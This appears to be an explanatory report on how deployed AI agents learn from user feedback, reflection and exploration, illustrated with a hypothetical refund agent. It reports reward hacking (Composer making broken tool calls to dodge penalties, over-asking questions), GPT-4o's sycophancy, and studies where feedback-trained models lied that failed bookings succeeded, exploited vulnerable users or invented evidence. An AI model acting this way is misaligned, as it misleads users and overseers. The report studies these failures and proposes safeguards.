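1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to change all the model's weights and applies the changes.
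4. The new version takes a set of regression tests, which check that it hasn't got worse. They include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant loss, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own current behaviour. The policy gradient formula requires on-policy data because it averages over actions that the current policy takes, and every update changes the policy.

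Training on old data can push a model too far. Suppose the refund agent's messages are too long, customers complain, and an update shortens them to the right length. If engineers then train on the old complaints again, the messages get even shorter. The old data contain no complaints about curt messages, so they can't correct this. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid off-policy training. They add that even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and progress requires large batches.

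In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the loop made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. These gains are useful but modest, and were reported without margins of error. The first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are weak evidence about problems that users don't notice.

### How Composer gamed its reward

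Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what its designers wanted it to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. This sounds like ordinary data cleaning, but Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt is then worth

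0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

If a call breaks, the example is discarded and counts as 0. On this scale, breaking the call has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

The model can learn this without planning to. On hard tasks, training lowers the probability of honest attempts, because most of them earn −1, but it never lowers the probability of a broken call. Probabilities add up to 1, so broken calls become more common. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. If a broken call earns −1, the honest attempt, with an average reward of −0.6, is again the better option.

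The second hack was harder to recognise as a hack. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a possible penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, and it began to do so. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking more and more questions. Engineers saw in their monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

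In both cases the model had a way out that carried no penalty. The refund agent has one too, since it can hand tickets to human staff. If the retailer leaves those tickets out of the training data, the agent will probably learn to hand over every angry customer.

Counting every failure still doesn't ensure that the model learns from each one. In a task with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a method that inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model towards those new probabilities for that turn only.

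### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. Willison (2025) highlighted a user's report that ChatGPT had praised an absurd business idea as genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

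The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding predicted user approval to the reward can make training favour flattery, even if the primary reward stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while predicted user approval is 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If approval is added with weight w, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.5.

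OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but neither check specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their impressions. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

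By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that this version of the model won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says testers raised concerns about tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company trusted the measured reactions of users over the judgement of people who had examined the model closely.

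OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### What models learn from approval

Meta has published more exact figures on training a chatbot to please its users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team trained a model to predict these reactions, then added its prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. The predictor seemed excellent, since its average score correlated at 0.95 with the real rate of Love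 reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

The researchers tested the new reward at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. In live A/B tests, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher, but helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The chatbot also started saying goodbye too often, with messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% of the total to 2.0% and 2.8%. The predictor was right about which messages would earn hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of help. People often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the models learned to end conversations, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason.

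Simulated users let researchers test worse outcomes safely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from users played by another model. One task closely resembles the refund agent's work. A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Before training, the model usually reported the failure. Afterwards, it often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

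In a separate task, simulated users discussed personal problems, and only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove problematic conversations before training. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

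Later work shows that the danger depends heavily on the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used GRPO to train 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of these tasks. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when playing a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81). The therapist role seems to make larger models more cautious, while in the advice task they were better at telling from a user's writing style who wanted validation. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

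Eshuijs and colleagues also note that on-policy data offers some protection, because training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful behaviour. Two models without safety training lacked this protection. Williams and colleagues had instead picked the best and worst of many conversations for training, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the data.

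Dishonesty learned from a few users may also spread beyond those conversations. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on its own conversations with simulated users and their feedback. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became less honest on separate tests.

Researchers disagree about how much human preferences contribute to sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement and found a weaker link. In three datasets, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. Much of that gap came from cases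 where the user was right.

The exception matters for production loops because thumbs-up ratings from customers are closer to the data in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like, than to Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's diverse values. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

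A model can still learn sycophancy when a judge replaces users as the source of reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validated the user's views. After GRPO training, models trained on rubrics promoting such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics promoting the opposite. The gap is small, and the researchers chose 20 values likely to cause it, but it appeared for all 20 and grew during training. A retailer that scores its agent on "empathy" should therefore check what its rubric rewards.

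Rewarding an agent for changing people's minds is riskier still. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in historical trials, using a fixed list of evidence. The models were rewarded for convincing another model that played a juror. When the juror was stubborn, invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications did not reliably help. Combining instructions on acceptable tactics, a few clean examples and a penalty for misconduct gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. A refund agent rewarded when customers accept a refusal could similarly start inventing policy.

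### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing else reveals the cheating. Real users object when the agent doesn't do the work they need, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. This argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

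That assumption is more plausible for code than for conversation. A programmer soon notices when the agent has changed nothing, and deletes edits that don't work. Flattery is pleasant at the time, and the users who tested the flawed GPT-4o liked it. Their reactions helped get it released. Users did expose the problem within days, but largely through public complaints after the full release, when ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users. At Meta, the version that said goodbye needlessly most often also received the most heart reactions. Even at Cursor, engineers monitoring the rate of edits found that the agent was asking too many clarifying questions.

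Users are therefore good at exposing a hack when they can see the result soon and have a reason to object. The refund agent's customers often have no such reason. They will complain about a wrongly refused refund but not about an undeserved one, so training on their ratings alone would correct wrongful refusals and encourage undeserved refunds.

### Building a safer reward

The company should score every attempt, including crashes, invalid calls, abandoned chats and cases that the agent hands to staff. It also needs to set a reward or penalty for each way the agent can avoid the task. A justified escalation might earn a small reward and an unnecessary one a penalty, with people checking a sample to tell the two apart.

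Using several signals protects the company only if they fail for different reasons. Thumbs-up ratings and return visits work poorly together because flattery can raise both. A better set for the refund agent would be the customer's rating, a check of the order database against the refund policy, and a staff review of randomly chosen tickets. At least one should stay out of the reward so that the agent is not trained directly to score well on it.

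If the reward is a weighted sum of signals, enough customer approval can make up for a broken rule. Han and colleagues suggest using the Love reward only where helpfulness is already high. For the refund agent, a five-star rating would then count only if the refund followed the policy.

Delayed outcomes show problems that a quick reaction misses, such as a customer who writes again about the same kettle or a refund that an auditor later reverses. But waiting for them conflicts with the need for on-policy data. A loop that updates every five hours would produce 144 new versions before a 30-day outcome was known. The company could slow the loop down or train a model to predict the outcome earlier, though Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are hard to model. The simpler option is to keep rewarding quick reactions and use the delayed outcomes to decide whether the loop may continue.

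Engineers should also track how often the agent does things that no reward measures directly, such as asking questions, escalating, apologising or saying goodbye. A sudden change in one of these rates can reveal reward hacking while satisfaction scores are still rising. They should break down results by customer type too, because an agent that treats 98% of people properly can look excellent on average while it exploits the other 2%.

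## How does an agent learn by reflecting on its own work?

A reward reduces a whole ticket to one number, so training takes many tickets to show which step mattered. Reflection, which produced the kettle note, also uses the rest of the record. A language model reads the trajectory, works out what went wrong and writes a lesson for later tasks.

### One failed ticket, two possible lessons

Suppose a customer orders a $45 lamp, a rug and a mirror, for $140 in all. The lamp arrives broken, and the refund agent pays back the full $140. A complete reflective system would handle this mistake in seven steps:

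1. Something triggers a review. Each night, code compares refunds with the order database, and it finds that this one was $95 too high. The customer gave five stars, so a system that reviewed only badly rated tickets would have missed it.
2. A model diagnoses the trajectory. The order lookup returned a total for the order and a price for each item, and the agent used the total.
3. The model writes a lesson: "If only some items are damaged, add up the prices of those items. Do not use the order total."
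4. The system checks the lesson by replaying the lamp ticket and several older tickets in a copy of the shop.
5. It stores the lesson with the ticket number, the date and the version of the lookup tool.
6. A week later, when a customer reports two chipped plates, a search retrieves the lesson and adds it to the agent's instructions.
7. The lesson expires when engineers replace the lookup tool with one that works out the refund itself.

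The model could have drawn a different lesson from the same trajectory: "Refunds above $100 are usually mistakes. Pass them to staff." This lesson fits the evidence, a single refund above $100 that was a mistake, and it would have prevented the overpayment. But a customer whose $180 coat arrives torn would now have to wait for a human. Both lessons fix the lamp ticket, so telling them apart requires replaying another ticket, such as an old one where a customer was rightly refunded for an expensive coat.

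Most published methods leave out at least one of the seven steps, usually the check or the expiry.

### What the reflecting model may rewrite

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version in which the model only adds notes. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the score and trajectory into a short written reflection. The actor reads the reflection and retries the task, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator passes an attempt. Memory usually holds only the last one to three reflections. In a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. A version that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended about 22 percentage points lower. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the method solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone.

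Reflexion's notes only have to help the agent retry the same task, for example by recording which drawers are empty. The refund agent rarely gets a second try at a ticket, so it needs lessons that apply to other tickets.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores such lessons. After each task, a judge labels the trajectory a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. A model then extracts several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. When a new task arrives, the system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then loads the lessons from the past tasks with the most similar embeddings.

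Storing lessons from past tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, from 40.5% with no memory to 48.8%, and cut the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Lessons from failures contributed to the improvement. On the shopping tasks, the agent scored 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The system adds every new lesson to the store without checking it and does not remove old ones.

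GEPA, one of the methods Shopify uses to tune its judge, rewrites the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pool that contains one simple prompt and repeat four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Show a model the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and have it revise the prompt.
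3. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks, and discard it unless the average score rises.
4. Score the surviving prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. The first step is less obvious than it looks, because a search that always picks the best prompt can get stuck refining one idea. GEPA therefore picks from a Pareto set, which here means the prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task. The chance of picking a prompt is proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads. These scores for four refund prompts are invented:

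| Prompt | Cracked kettle | Late parcel | Lost parcel | Late return | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1/4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.70 | 1/4 |
| C | 0.2 | **0.9** | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1/2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |

A greedy search would revise only prompt B. GEPA revises C half the time, which handles parcels well and may only lack instructions for broken goods. It never revises D, which has the same average score as C but isn't the best on any task.

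In tests on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always picking the best prompt raised it by 6.1. Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Weight training with GRPO reached 48.9% and used 24,000 attempts per task, compared with roughly 1,800 to 7,100 for GEPA. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

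Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic Context Engineering* that rewriting an agent's notes in full can destroy what it has learned. They studied an older method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all of its notes at every step. After 60 steps the notes filled 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

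ACE edits a playbook in small steps. A generator does the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. A reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into a few short entries. Ordinary code, not a model, then merges these into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier, so the system can change it without touching the rest, and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps such as email, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. The generator, reflector and curator all used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model supplying the lessons.

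*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the reflecting model the most freedom, since that model can rewrite the program that decides what the agent stores, retrieves and reads. The reflecting model is a coding agent with access to a folder that holds the code, scores and full trajectories of every version of the program tried so far. It reads whatever it finds useful and writes a new version. The system tests this version, adds the results to the folder and starts again. A typical run tries about 60 versions in 20 rounds.

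On held-out examples from three text classification tasks, the version the search selected averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for ACE. On the tasks used during the search, the median version scored 50.0% when the coding agent could read the full trajectories, but only 34.9% when it got scores and written summaries instead. Meta-Harness also scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, against 74.7% for a leading hand-built harness. That result is weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks.

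Each of these methods beats its rivals in the paper that introduced it, so the headline gains should be discounted somewhat. In Lee and colleagues' tests, ACE did no better than a prompt containing all the training examples (40.8%), and it added four times as much text. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested ACE and two other methods under one protocol and found that ACE made only modest gains on held-out tasks. It also found that useful intermediate versions of agents got worse later in a run. Chen and colleagues compared ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness on changing streams of tasks and found that learning one kind of task often reduced performance on another.

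### Reflection without outside evidence

In the lamp example, the order database revealed the mistake. Many systems instead ask a model to look over its own work and improve it, which can do more harm than good. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, b the share of right answers that reflection spoils, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The share of right answers afterwards is

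p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

If reflection spoils 10% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones, an agent that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 54%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. With these values, reflection helps only below a starting accuracy of 75%. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) summarizes earlier research that agrees with this, in which reflection helped most when questions were hard, initial accuracy was low and answers were verified externally. In that paper's method, the agent reflects only on answers that an external checker has marked as wrong. If the checker is reliable, reflection spoils no right answers, so it can't lower the score.

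Without a checker, the model has to find the error itself. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites evidence that models have more trouble finding a mistake in their reasoning than correcting it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people on matched revision tasks and found that the weakest step varied with the task and the model. When a model revised its work without new information, it did much the same as generating another answer from scratch. On subjective tasks, revision also made the answers more uniform.

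Tools sometimes supply the missing evidence. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tested whether models notice mistakes in their own tool calls. They did better when the tool returned an explicit error than when they had called the wrong tool with valid inputs, because such a call appears to succeed. Weaker models also flagged correct steps as errors. The mistake in the lamp refund would be hard to notice because $140 was a valid amount and the payment tool reported success.

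A second model may catch more errors, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that separately trained critics improve reasoning, while self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots. It also reports that internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If the refund agent has never seen the rule that sale items get store credit, it will review its cash refund for a sale item and approve it.

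Evidence is mixed on how accurate the feedback must be. The judge that Ouyang and colleagues used on shopping tasks was right only 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges with different accuracy levels, the agent did about equally well with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, though perfect labels worked best. Zhang and colleagues got a less reassuring result on FiNER, which requires sorting terms in financial documents into 139 types. When ACE learned on the job without the correct answers, its score fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. When it had the answers, its score rose to 76.7%. On a second financial task involving calculations, ACE gained 11 points even without the answers.

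A plausible explanation is that advice about using a website can be sound even if the judge mislabels the attempt, but a lesson about what a term means depends on the label being correct. The refund agent can probably learn to navigate the order system from rough feedback, but it needs reliable verdicts to learn who qualifies for a refund.

### How wrong lessons spread

An uncorrected lesson can affect several later tickets. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports controlled experiments on three agents that store past work and retrieve it for similar tasks. When a stored record contained an error, the agent tended to repeat the error on the new task. If the system stored that work too, the agent then had two bad examples to draw on in later tasks. Correct records also did harm when they looked similar to the new task but didn't fit it. The paper recommends checking the quality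 of each record before storing it.

Deleting the bad record may not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", a cycle in which the agent acts on a faulty lesson and a model then derives a new lesson from the resulting trajectory. Suppose the rule about refunds above $100 gets into the store. The agent passes the torn coat to staff, who pay the customer, and the judge marks the ticket as a success. The reflecting model then writes, "Escalating expensive damaged goods leads to good outcomes." If an engineer later deletes the first rule, the second remains, supported by a real, successful ticket.

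Wang and colleagues propose storing only trajectories and their outcomes. When a task arrives, a model reads the relevant ones and writes guidance for that task alone. Across several benchmarks and models, this gave the best overall success on held-out tasks and the lowest average cost in model calls among the memory designs they tested. This fits the finding that Meta-Harness learned much more from full trajectories than from summaries. However, a trajectory shaped by an old mistake can still mislead the model that reads it.

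### The Self-Healing Harness

Another approach is to keep written rules, but only those that prove useful. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let the agent write its own rules, while software outside the agent's control decides which ones to keep.

The system scores the agent's progress after every turn. It reacts if a score falls more than 0.15 below its earlier peak, or fails to improve for ten turns while its peak is still below 0.5. If a more detailed check, such as whether the agent called the right tool, also finds a failure, the system saves the session for later replay and then posts a notice in a shared workspace. The agent can read the notice, inspect what happened and write a rule, which takes effect provisionally.

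To test the rule, the system replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that went well on at least some measures. Let Δ be the change in a score between the original session and the replay. The rule becomes permanent if

Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failed session, and
Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed session.

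When replay isn't possible, the system checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least five percentage points less frequent. This test is much easier to pass. If there is no earlier history, the system treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so one session out of three without the failure is enough to keep the rule. The test also includes no protected cases.

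The experiments used four models on four sets of tasks: AppWorld, Terminal-Bench, and airline and retail customer service. Over the 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. The system rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) helped with the failure that had prompted them but made something else worse, as the rule about refunds above $100 would. A system that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

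That count could be too high or too low. Agents vary from run to run, and Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict. If five sessions have four scores each, and each score has an independent 3% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, a harmless rule would fail 46% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the larger drops, including one of 0.60 in task completion. Two protected cases are also too few to catch many harmful rules. If a rule harms one ticket in 20, two randomly chosen tickets have only about a 10% chance of revealing the harm.

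The effect on the agents' work was small. Average task completion was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The larger of those two gains was from 0.669 to 0.701, on retail service with Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment also doesn't show that the gate produced the gains, because the baseline agent wrote no rules and got no notices. Isolating the gate's effect would require running a version that accepts every rule immediately. Tayebati and colleagues designed that version but didn't run it.

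Approving rules one at a time didn't ensure that they worked well as a set either. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness began 0.017 ahead of the baseline and finished 0.016 behind, while the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed its own test, but the rules may have conflicted with one another, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model. The system periodically replays its saved cases with all the rules active, but this check is designed to catch clear drops in individual cases, and the loss here was small and spread over many tasks.

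The harness raised total cost by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long, mostly because the agent waits for its scores after each turn. A customer in a live chat would notice that delay, so a retailer would probably do the scoring overnight.

### Choices for a company

A company first has to decide who may write to memory. It's reasonable to let the agent propose lessons, but letting it approve them removes the check. In the Self-Healing Harness, the agent can't edit the scoring, the gate, the replay cases or the record of why the system kept a rule. A customer's message, such as "remember that returns are free for a year", should stay in the ticket and never become an instruction. A staff member should give final approval to lessons that change how much the agent may pay or whom it may pay.

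Each lesson should cite the tickets it came from and a fact from outside the agent, such as the $95 mismatch in the order database. It should also list the older lessons the agent had loaded at the time, so that an engineer who deletes a bad lesson can find the later ones derived from it. The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. One ticket can establish that the order lookup returns two different prices, but a claim about what customers prefer needs many tickets and, before it affects every customer, the same kind of statistical test as any other release.

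Sharing lessons between customers spreads useful knowledge faster, but it also spreads mistakes and private details. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a compromise with separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, families of related groups and the whole agent. A lesson should move to a wider playbook only after it has proved useful in several groups. The lamp lesson could eventually reach every retailer that uses the same lookup tool. A note that one customer prefers store credit should stay with that customer, and one retailer's returns policy should never reach another's agent.

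Finally, an agent needs a way to drop outdated lessons. Reflexion drops old notes when its small memory fills up, which is too crude for a company with hundreds of valid rules. ACE is more selective because it counts how often each lesson helped or harmed, but those counts depend on the agent's own judgment of what misled it. It would be safer to link each lesson to the tool and policy versions it was based on, and make the lesson provisional again when either changes. The company could also limit the number of active lessons and retire those that the agent hasn't used for months. Storing only trajectories, as Wang and colleagues propose, doesn't avoid the problem, because trajectories go out of date too.

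## How can an agent try new behaviour without harming the people it serves?

Suppose the refund agent has learned to refund every broken kettle, and most customers are happy with that. Its logs now contain thousands of refunds and no replacements, so we can't tell from them whether customers would have preferred a new kettle. More training on the same logs only strengthens the habit. GRPO doesn't help either, because it learns from differences in reward between attempts, and identical attempts earn the same reward.

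To learn more, the agent has to explore, which means trying options that don't look best so far. But each trial involves a real customer, and there are good reasons not to try some options. An agent that responded at random would refuse valid refunds and approve fraudulent ones, even though these are already known to be mistakes.

### Choosing when to explore

An exploration policy is a rule for when to try something other than the option that currently looks best. The simplest, called epsilon-greedy, picks a random option with a small probability ε and the best-looking option otherwise. Say the retailer allows three remedies for damaged goods: a refund, a replacement or store credit. With ε = 0.1, about 100 of every 1,000 customers get a random remedy, so about 33 get store credit, and this rate stays the same no matter how many of them complain.

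Thompson sampling spends its trials more carefully. As *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes it, the method keeps a belief about each option's success rate in the form of a Beta distribution. If the agent starts with no opinion, the two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. For each ticket, the method draws a random success rate from each belief, picks the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's belief with the result. With invented records, the choice looks like this:

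| Remedy | Successes so far | Belief | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 80 of 100 | Beta(81, 21) | about 82% |
| Replacement | 7 of 10 | Beta(8, 4) | about 18% |
| Store credit | 2 of 10 | Beta(3, 9) | below 0.01% |

Replacements have a worse record than refunds, but ten cases are too few to rule out that replacements are better, so the agent keeps trying them. It has almost stopped trying store credit, because another trial is very unlikely to change its choice.

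Both methods need a short list of options and a quick way to judge each trial. A language model can answer a ticket in countless ways, so people have to draw up the list. Neither method limits the harm done while it learns. For example, before it has any records, Thompson sampling picks all three remedies equally often.

### A budget for failed trials

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, proposed such a limit. (A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees the reward for that option only.) In their example, a fictional company wants to test new website content but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If rₛ is the reward on ticket s and bₛ is what the baseline would have earned on it, the constraint is

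r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + bₜ) for every t

The baseline is the company's current way of working, and α is the share of its reward that the company is willing to lose.

Suppose the incumbent refund agent succeeds on 80% of tickets and the retailer sets α at 0.02. Over 1,000 tickets the incumbent would succeed on 800 on average, so the total must be at least 784, which permits a loss of 16. A trial that is certain to fail loses 0.8 of an expected success, which allows 16 / 0.8 = 20 trials. A remedy that works 70% of the time loses only 0.1 per trial, which allows 160. But a new remedy's success rate is unknown at first, so the agent has to start by assuming that every trial will fail.

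The agent also can't use all 20 trials on the first morning, because the constraint applies at every moment. Each ordinary ticket adds 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 to the budget, and a guaranteed failure subtracts 0.784, so the agent needs 49 ordinary tickets before each trial.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest plausible success rate. It tries that option only if the budget would stay at zero or above even if the options it has used were as bad as is plausible given the data. Otherwise, it uses the baseline. Once there is enough evidence that replacements do about as well as refunds, they no longer use up the budget, and the agent can offer them freely.

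The guarantee covers only expected successes. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that no algorithm can guarantee actual reward, since luck affects every outcome. The incumbent's total over 1,000 tickets would typically vary by about 13 successes through luck alone, nearly as much as the permitted loss of 16, so a retailer can't check the constraint from one week's total.

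Customers sometimes give feedback by choosing between two draft answers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, 2026) shows that an existing safety test can stop the learner from improving in this setting. The paper proposes showing the baseline next to an informative alternative whenever the learner has to act cautiously. In experiments, this method met the safety constraint but reduced reward moderately.

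### Learning from old tickets

Logs can sometimes replace trials. If the old agent varied its behaviour, the company can estimate how a new agent would have done by giving more weight to the tickets on which the old one happened to act as the new one would. This is inverse-propensity weighting. For n logged tickets,

V = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the ticket, aᵢ the action taken, rᵢ the reward, and π the probability that each agent would take that action.

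Say the old agent offered refunds on 80 of 100 tickets, with 64 successes, and replacements on 20, with 18 successes. The new agent would offer refunds 40% of the time and replacements 60%. Each refund ticket gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each replacement ticket 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The estimate is (64 × 0.5 + 18 × 3) / 100 = 86%, compared with 82% for the old agent. But one more failure among the 20 replacement tickets would lower the estimate by three points.

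If the old agent had never offered a replacement, the formula would divide by zero, so the agent needs some randomness for its logs to be useful. The company also has to log the probability of each action. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that these probabilities greatly affect the estimate's accuracy in finite samples.

The method becomes unreliable on long tasks because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. For example, if the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step and the new agent chooses one of them 60% of the time, each ratio is either 1.2 or 0.8. After 20 steps, the weights range from about 0.01 to 38. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the variance grows with the average squared weight. In this example, that average is 1.04 to the power of the number of steps. An estimate from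 10,000 logged tickets is therefore about as precise as one from 4,600 unweighted tickets at 20 steps, and from only four at 200 steps.

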